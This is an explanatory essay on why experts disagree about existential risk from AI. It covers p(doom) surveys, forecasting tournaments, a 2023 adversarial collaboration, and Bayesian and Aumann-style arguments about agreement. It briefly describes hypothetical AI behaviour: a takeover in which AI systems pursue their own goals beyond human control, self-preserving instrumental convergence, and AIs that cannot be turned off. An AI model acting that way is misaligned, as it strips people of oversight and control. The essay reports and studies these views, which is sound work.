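# Why expert disagreement about AI risk resists argument, and what time face to face changes

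## The disagreement about AI risk and how it is measured

The debate about AI risk concerns the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In May 2023, many leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers of similar standing think the idea is fanciful. Participants often sum up their view in one number, called "p(doom)". This number is a credence, which is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%.

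Experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, at 99.9%, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, below 0.01%. Argument has done little to narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that forecasters from both ends of the range worked through the question together in 2023, and neither side moved far toward the other. Why does argument change so little, and does meeting in person help?

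### The range of views in 2026

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. In the transcript, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he adds that he has no quantitative model and regards any figure as someone's subjective opinion. He would call a takeover something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he expects a slower course and hopes for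 a much lower probability. In September he had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, as Infobae noted in *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems share human values, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

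Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor hold one of the best-developed contrary views. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, groups AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species with a will of its own. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects a change perhaps as large as the industrial revolutions, says that the two are "not AI skeptics" and calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about. But he sees many bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it does to the world, and he expects them to spread the effects, good and bad, over decades.

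Surveys show how researchers' opinions are spread between these positions. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, reached about 18,500 AI researchers by email and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. People still quote these figures often, though they are three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its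 *FAQ* of October 2025 still described the results as forthcoming.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly polls a group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), on many questions about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Quoting a single number therefore makes the typical panelist seem much more certain than they are.

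### How the question changes the answer

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks.

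| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reporter could truthfully write that experts put the risk at 0.08% or at 10%. The harm threshold matters even more. The same panel's median for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62%. The difference in thresholds explains much of the gap between LEAP and a study in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that study's result as a one-in-five chance of mass harm within five years. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the study defined catastrophe as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030, so financial losses alone would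 qualify.

Disagreement about AI risk can look smaller when the question covers a longer period and more outcomes. In the 2023 collaboration, the "skeptics" and the "concerned" gave very different estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute also asked both groups about the next thousand years and counted major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being along with extinction. On that question, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

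Even the format of the answer affects people's estimates. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), cites an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in a "1 in X" format gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Few people will write 0.000007% in a box that asks for a percentage, and many respondents probably had no settled number in mind.

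In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suspects that some of the dispute about AI comes from experts using a single number to answer different questions: how likely an outcome is, how certain they can be of it, and how plausible it is. Lohn illustrates the difference with a die of which an observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible sides, the likelihood of a star is one in three. The observer's certainty of a star is only one in six, since only one side is known to have one. The plausibility of a star is four in six, because the three hidden sides might all have stars.

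The figures attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, range from 10% to above 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10–20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of all humans dying within a decade was not unreasonable and that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites his independent personal assessment as above 50%, on a page entitled *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* He may have changed his mind between these statements, but they also cover different time periods.

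Differences in wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. The skeptics and the concerned answered the same question about 2100, with the same definition, and Lohn gives the skeptics' estimate as 0.1% and the concerned group's as 25%.

### Four things people disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about what will happen. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks down the outlook of many people who work on AI safety into a chain of forecasts: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every mental task, and the world will change radically very soon afterward. Each forecast combines a claim about direction with one about speed and scale, and a person can accept the direction without the speed, as Narayanan and Kapoor come close to doing.

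Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but researchers who disagree about whether AGI already exists must be interpreting the definition or the abilities of current systems differently. The word "doom" is also ambiguous. Christiano counts a future in which people survive without control as a takeover, whereas someone who takes "doom" to mean extinction could expect the same future and report a lower probability.

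People also differ over what matters. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, examine the disagreement between researchers who work on present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, and those who work on controlling future systems. The two groups assign very different credences to AI escaping control, and they also weigh people's interests differently. Researchers who work on control mainly aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while those who work on present harms give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two people could therefore agree on a 5% risk and still disagree about whether it deserves the next grant. Bristow and colleagues add that the two camps are stereotypes, and that people's actual views on questions such as open-source models and the power of AI companies don't divide neatly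 between them.

The last disagreement is about what to do. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Shivam explained in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they were not asking for a pause. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether AI risks call for extraordinary government intervention at all, in an essay subtitled "Let’s not skip the hard work of AI governance".

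An expert's position on one of these matters poorly predicts their position on the others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

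### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers build the systems. Safety researchers study how the systems might fail or escape control. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Each group has some claim to authority on AI risk. Experts in most fields earn trust by having their judgments tested against outcomes, but none of these groups has yet seen whether AI leads to catastrophe.

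Survey results depend on which experts are asked. On a five-point scale of agreement, the safety researchers in Field's survey averaged 1.3 for the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs, while academics averaged 2.9 and industry staff 2.7. Field also found that 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to seek the same intermediate ends, such as self-preservation. People who knew less about it were more likely to think the risks were overstated. Field infers that some doubt about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry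 about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers also made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge.

Self-selection affects any group that forms around AI risk. The organizers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. A doubter can discount safety researchers as self-selected too. A worried person can reply that machine-learning researchers have careers to protect, and that being skilled at building a system does not make them skilled at predicting its failures.

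Some of these suspicions do not apply to forecasters, but their record covers short-range questions and their performance on AI has been patchy. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the levels that AI models reached on four benchmarks by 2025, and domain experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason not to defer to them on the pace of AI, but a weaker reason not to defer to them on extinction, because pace is only one part of that argument.

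Yudkowsky and Soares see the split among senior scientists as a sign of an immature field that builds ever more powerful machines without understanding them, and they find that alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Both pairs reason from the same limits in what the experts know.

### Credence, odds and evidence

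A person's credence before a given piece of evidence comes in is the prior, and the change that follows is the update. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states how large the update should be. It is simplest in odds, which set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

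In the two groups from 2023, the concerned group's credence of 25% means odds of 1:3, and the skeptics' credence of 0.1% means odds of 1:999. The first odds are 333 times the second. To reach 25%, a skeptic therefore needs evidence that is 333 times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it will not. A concerned person needs equally strong evidence in the other direction to come down to 0.1%. Single findings are rarely that strong. If each finding is twice as likely when the claim is true, it takes nine independent findings to pass 333, because eight multiply to only 256.

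Suppose both see the same alarming event and agree that it is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The concerned person's odds go from 1:3 to 10:3, or 77%. The skeptic's go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. Each has updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. Their odds still differ by a factor of 333, because both were multiplied by the same likelihood ratio. Evidence they interpret the same way will bring their probabilities close together only if it is strong enough to push both close to 0 or 100%. Otherwise, for them to agree, one has to learn something the other has already taken into account, or start to interpret the evidence differently.

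## Two experiments in which skeptics and worried experts tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people on opposite sides of the AI risk debate to learn what the other side knew. In 2022 it put superforecasters and specialists into teams and offered money for persuasive arguments. In 2023 it chose 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them work on the disagreement for eight weeks. The two sides still disagreed substantially at the end of both experiments.

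### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and finished a month before ChatGPT came out. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The 59 questions covered near-term events as well as human extinction by 2100.

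Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because the answer comes too late for anyone to collect, and no one could collect after human extinction. For questions beyond 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. It also tried out bonuses for people who did this accurately and wrote persuasive rationales, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Participants thus had a financial reason to find out how the other side thought and to argue well, but no comparable reason to change their own long-range forecasts, which this kind of scoring ignores.

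The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 alive. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI experts' median forecasts for AI by 2100 were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The experts' odds were about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Experts gave higher estimates for the other dangers too, but the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

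The Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so the disagreement probably involved something broader than their views on AI.

### The suspicion that the participants had not taken in the arguments

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. In July 2023 he looked for reasons to dismiss the tournament's much lower numbers. He did not think poor incentives could explain them, because most of the money rewarded something other than predicting extinction. He also did not think the forecasters were stupid. Where the past was a clear guide, as with natural pandemics, both groups used it sensibly and reached similar answers.

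He found it more plausible that they didn't know the subject well enough. He suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who make robot arms. A couple of months of discussion, which also had to cover a dozen other questions, seemed to him too little for even a smart person to absorb the topic.

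Much of his evidence came from Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. The organizers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more. He thought this spread their efforts to persuade each other too thinly. He would have preferred arguing about a few cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger question. His examples were when AI would become dangerous if it did not share human aims, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

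McCluskey's account of the conversations is discouraging. Many superforecasters saw the recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who put causal reasoning into mathematical form, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey assumed the person had other doubts that never came up.

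He also blamed himself. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where people take AI risk seriously, that he had mostly forgotten smart people could disagree, and he had no case ready for them. So even a motivated, well-informed advocate may have failed to present the argument in a form skeptics could use.

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. A survey after the tournament suggests that this is too high. When the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. This doesn't rule out his guess, because AI about as capable as people might be much less dangerous than AI far beyond them, and as Astral Codex Ten points out, the tournament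 had no question about superintelligence.

Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real. He then did what the participants mostly had not done and changed his own estimate in response to the other side's, lowering it from 33% to somewhere between 20% and 25%. This reduced the odds by a factor of between 1.5 and 2. McCluskey's report was the main reason he did not update further. He felt some pull to defer to unnamed experts with unspecified expertise, but much less once he had read their arguments. Their forecasting records could not have settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

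### Eight weeks of supervised argument

By the time Alexander published his post, the institute had run a second experiment that addressed most of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out what would settle the matter. The rules usually require each side to describe the other's view fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change its mind. Participants worked on a single subject from 1 April to 31 May 2023.

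Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for careful reasoning and for being easy to work with. To find eleven concerned participants, the researchers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the project. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the field. They wanted people who would probably give a figure above 10% and could explain it clearly.

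Before the project, the skeptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that advanced AI could transform the world within decades. They also read other texts that the funder's staff had suggested. Most of them attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

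Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in the few times the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. The callers had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes that events could settle by 2030. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some put in more time unpaid. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

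At the start and end, both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A collapse counted as one only if it left the world's population or economy tiny for a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
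| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Nearly all of that seems to come from the concerned group, whose median dropped five points while the skeptics' rose by 0.02. The two changes are closer in size when measured as odds. The concerned group's median fell by a factor of 1.33, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the skeptics' rose by a factor of 1.2, from 1:999 to about 1:832. Together, these changes reduced the ratio between the two groups' odds by a factor of 1.6, from about 333 to about 208.

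A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 could have moved one group just as far toward the other. At the start, a skeptic needed nine independent findings, each doubling the odds, to reach the concerned group's view, and at the end still needed eight.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more moved up only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' median forecast rose but their mean fell, so by the latter measure they ended the project slightly less worried than they began it.

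### What moved the people who moved

April and May 2023 were an unusual time to measure opinions about AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to these policy responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public awareness had shifted so fast that coordination or a research slowdown looked more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

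Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is the sort of fact a discussion can bring up. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and so may have been no less worried than before. The third gave no explanation. Any evidence that argument persuaded people in the concerned group therefore comes from only one or two of them.

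Argument and news are harder to separate than this count suggests, though. The third person who mentioned policy had gone from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which had hardly figured in the original estimate. News may have prompted that thinking, but so may eight weeks of questions from skeptics who kept saying that society would respond to danger. No comparison group followed the same news without taking part, so nobody can tell how far the concerned group's median would have fallen anyway.

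These updates also surprised the people who made them. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how various policies would affect their estimates, concerned participants often expected little change. For example, the group's median estimate was 21% whether or not governments required companies to test AI models before deployment. But a few of them later revised their estimates substantially because policymakers had begun to pay attention. If people can't predict what will change their own minds, they can't easily tell an opponent which arguments would.

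### Whether each side could state the other's case

If the tournament had failed because people did not know the arguments, the collaboration should have worked better, and the skeptics should have moved most, because they had the reading list and the expert sessions and put in more than twice the hours. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested understanding more directly, with a final survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the case each group made for itself with the case its opponents made for it.

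The skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong within a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments should not carry too much weight without real examples. The concerned participants attributed all of these arguments to them. One wrote, "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that several conditions would have to hold together. The skeptics knew that their opponents relied on the speed of progress, the unsolved technical problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, instrumental convergence, and the incentives that push companies to be careless. One skeptic, under the alias Blake, answering as a concerned participant, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

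There was already a hint of this in the tournament's scoring. Superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as other experts did. They knew roughly what the experts believed but did not change their own views.

This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, but the survey was a fairly easy test. The researchers pooled each group's answers, so a group could produce a complete list even if no member could have done so alone. They also judged the resemblance themselves. A stricter test would have mixed genuine statements with imitations and asked members of each camp to tell them apart.

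The lists also differ in ways that might matter. The skeptics said that there is too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. Neither point has a heading in the concerned participants' version of the skeptics' case. The concerned participants did mention elsewhere in their answers that economic change is slow, so they had not missed the question of timing altogether.

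The concerned participants argued that survival itself requires many things to go right. The nearest equivalent in the skeptics' summary is the much weaker claim that powerful and poorly understood technology is inherently risky. The skeptics were also much more likely to name the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, as one of the best arguments for concern. A person can accept that argument and still give a forecast of 0.1%. Some skeptics may therefore have credited their opponents with a good case for taking precautions, when their opponents had argued that the probability was high.

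Being able to repeat an argument also doesn't show that a person understands why others find it convincing. A juror who accurately summarizes the prosecution's case and then votes to acquit may have weighed the case and found it weak, or may have learned its points without seeing how they support one another. Either juror could give the same summary. Rosenberg and colleagues allow for a deeper level of understanding that might take longer to reach.

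The researchers asked participants for their general opinion of the other group, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with their opponents, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. These ratings are respectable after two months of argument about human extinction, but some real misunderstanding may have remained.

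Many skeptics thought some people would survive almost anything, which keeps an estimate of extinction risk low even for someone who expects terrible harm. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned group. The concerned group's median odds were about 47 times the skeptics'. The two groups therefore disagreed strongly about mass death as well as extinction.

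### Who took part and how they talked

The institute picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, which made the experiment a hard test of persuasion. It left out people who put the risk at a few percent, who might have been easier to move in either direction. The concerned group was also much more worried than most experts. Its median started at 25%, while the tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction, which is only a somewhat narrower outcome. This choice of people explains some of the difference between the six- to eightfold gap of 2022 and the 333-fold gap of 2023.

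In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so one participant raising a forecast by 0.02 percentage points could account for the rise in the skeptics' median from 0.10% to 0.12%. The figures rule out a large shift toward agreement in these groups, but they are too imprecise to show which group was more open to persuasion.

Having the funder's staff find the concerned participants answered the complaint that the tournament had lacked people who could make the case for AI risk well. But it also meant that an organization known for its interest in AI risk helped choose both the concerned advocates and the skeptics' reading. The concerned group had no equivalent course in the skeptical case and spent far fewer hours on the project. The experiment is therefore better evidence that skeptics can study the worried case at length without accepting it than that concerned people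 can do the same with the skeptical case.

Recruitment was uneven in the tournament too. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading danger. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, they would be poor representatives of their fields, and it would be a little more surprising that they neither persuaded the superforecasters nor were persuaded by them.

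Alexander described the plan for the tournament as getting experts and superforecasters "in the same room", but team members exchanged written comments instead. Participants who discussed the experience under the announcement found this frustrating. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the reasoning by the time it came. The same person never felt a connection with their dozen teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Another had often changed views in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn.

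The 2023 collaboration added 35 hours of moderated calls between pairs of participants, or only a little over three hours per person. The median skeptic spent about 77 more hours reading, forecasting, writing and attending a few group sessions. Participants never met in person. Both experiments are good evidence about what careful written argument can do between people who barely know each other, and the second adds a small amount of evidence about talking. Neither tested whether a long acquaintance, or several days in the same building, would have changed more.

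### How adversarial collaborations end in other fields

Researchers who try this method on other subjects don't often change each other's minds either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in 18 such projects, mostly in psychology and neighboring fields, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. The subjects included goal setting, prejudice and whether side-to-side eye movements help people remember words. Twenty-nine scholars from 13 projects answered a survey or gave an interview.

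Respondents rarely abandoned their original theory. More often they came away with a better idea of where each side's theory held. One said people don't seem to change their minds much: "They just open them a little wider." Another reported that the data had supported their own team, and that the other side probably had to change its views but was "slow to come around". Personal conflict was rare and mostly minor. The work took more effort than an ordinary project, but most respondents thought the results were better for it and would do it again.

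This record probably makes the method look better than it is. All 29 came from projects that had ended in publication or were close to it, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of superforecasting research, co-wrote both the survey and the 2023 study of AI risk, and he and his co-authors openly advocate adversarial collaboration. Even so, the usual outcome was refinement.

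Those scholars could also test their disagreements with experiments, which the 22 participants in 2023 could not. One team found that its own analytical choice had partly caused the clash with the existing model, and its members changed their minds. Another project produced no statistically significant result in either direction, and one of its members doubted that anyone had changed their mind. The skeptics and the concerned participants had no experiment that could show within eight weeks whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. They could read the same texts, question each other's reasoning and agree on some things to watch for by 2030, but the only new data during the project came from the news.

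## Why ideal reasoners would agree and real experts do not

At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, although each side knew fairly well what the other believed and why. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Real experts must therefore fail to meet at least one of his conditions, and what might bring their estimates closer depends on which one.

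### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that if two people have the same prior but have since learned different things, their credences in a claim must be equal if those credences are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. This can happen when people tell each other something directly and trust what they hear. The proof also assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule and that this is common knowledge.

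To see why the theorem holds, suppose the two people are Ann and Bob, and it is common knowledge that Ann's credence is 70%. Imagine an onlooker who has the same prior but knows only what is common knowledge between them. The onlooker can't tell what evidence Ann has, but any evidence she might have leads to 70%, so the onlooker's credence must also be 70%. If it were also common knowledge that Bob's credence was 40%, the same reasoning would put the onlooker's credence at 40%. The onlooker can't hold both credences, so if Ann's and Bob's credences are common knowledge, they must be equal.

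Ann and Bob can know each other's credences and still disagree. In an example of Aumann's, someone draws card 1 from four cards numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether the card is in the lower or the upper pair, so she knows it is a 1 or a 2 and her credence is 50%. Bob learns only whether it is the 4. He knows it isn't, so his credence is 33%. Bob knows that Ann is at 50%, because she would be at 50% with either pair. Ann knows that Bob is at 33%, because she has ruled out the 4. They can disagree because Bob isn't sure that Ann knows his credence. He can't rule out card 3, and if the card were the 3, Ann couldn't rule out the 4.

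Now Bob says "33%". Ann already knew that was his credence, but his saying it makes it public that the card is not the 4. If she had the upper pair, she would now know that the card was the 3 and drop to 0%. Instead she repeats "50%". Bob concludes that the card is a 1 or a 2 and moves to 50%. They have reached agreement by sharing only their credences.

### How much they would have to say

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people who take turns stating their credences and updating on what they hear will always end up agreeing, if they share a prior and the number of possibilities is finite. Each informative statement rules out some possibilities, until no more can be ruled out. They also showed that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last round and then agree.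 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, add that an outsider with a finite transcript of two people's credences can never rule out that both were perfectly rational, so the small changes of 2023 don't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that roughly 1/(δε²) messages are enough, where ε is the largest gap between their credences that the two people will accept and δ is the chance, judged from their shared prior, that the gap is still larger. Aaronson had suspected, and tried to prove, that the conversation might take absurdly long, which would explain why real people don't finish it. The number of messages needed does not depend on how much either person knows. While they are far apart, each message is likely to move someone's credence noticeably up or down, and a credence can't keep moving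 that much for long because it has to stay between 0 and 100%.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson report in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) that after two ideal reasoners exchange about a thousand bits, or about two lines of typed text, the chance that their estimates differ by more than 10 percentage points is below 10%. Working out the updates is harder, and Aaronson admits that his procedure for people with limited computing power is not practical. Still, a lack of conversation is a poor explanation for a disagreement that lasted through eight weeks of discussion.

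The theory also predicts how a rational disagreement should go, and real ones go differently. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance by 2050 and Alice tells him that she gives them 90%. If they share a prior and trust each other, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, though it could be 85% or 95%. Likewise, a concerned participant who had just told a skeptic "25%" should have expected a reply of around 25%. In a talk for high-school students, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), Aaronson describes mathematicians who argue furiously at a blackboard and five minutes later argue just as furiously for the opposite sides. He thinks rational people should argue this way. He finds it closer to haggling when each side gives a little ground and keeps its position, as happened in 2023.

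These results do not guarantee that the agreed credence is accurate. Two people can agree on a credence that differs from the one they would reach by pooling all their evidence, although Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the conditions under which the agreed estimate is close to correct as an open question.

### What a different prior does

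A coin favors either heads or tails by two to one, and nobody knows which. Ann sees one toss land heads. Bob sees two other tosses land tails. A coin that favors heads is twice as likely to land heads as one that favors tails, so each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. The table shows Ann's and Bob's credences that the coin favors heads, with two different starting credences for Bob.

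| | Ann | Bob, if he starts at 50% | Bob, if he starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| After own tosses | 67% | 20% | 0.25% |
| After pooling all three tosses | 33% | 33% | 0.5% |

If Ann and Bob both start at 50%, they end up at the same credence, because together they have seen one head and two tails, which makes the odds 1:2. If Bob starts at 1% instead, they still end up with the same evidence and agree on what every toss means, but Ann is at 33% and Bob is at 0.5%. Her odds are 99 times his, as they were before the first toss.

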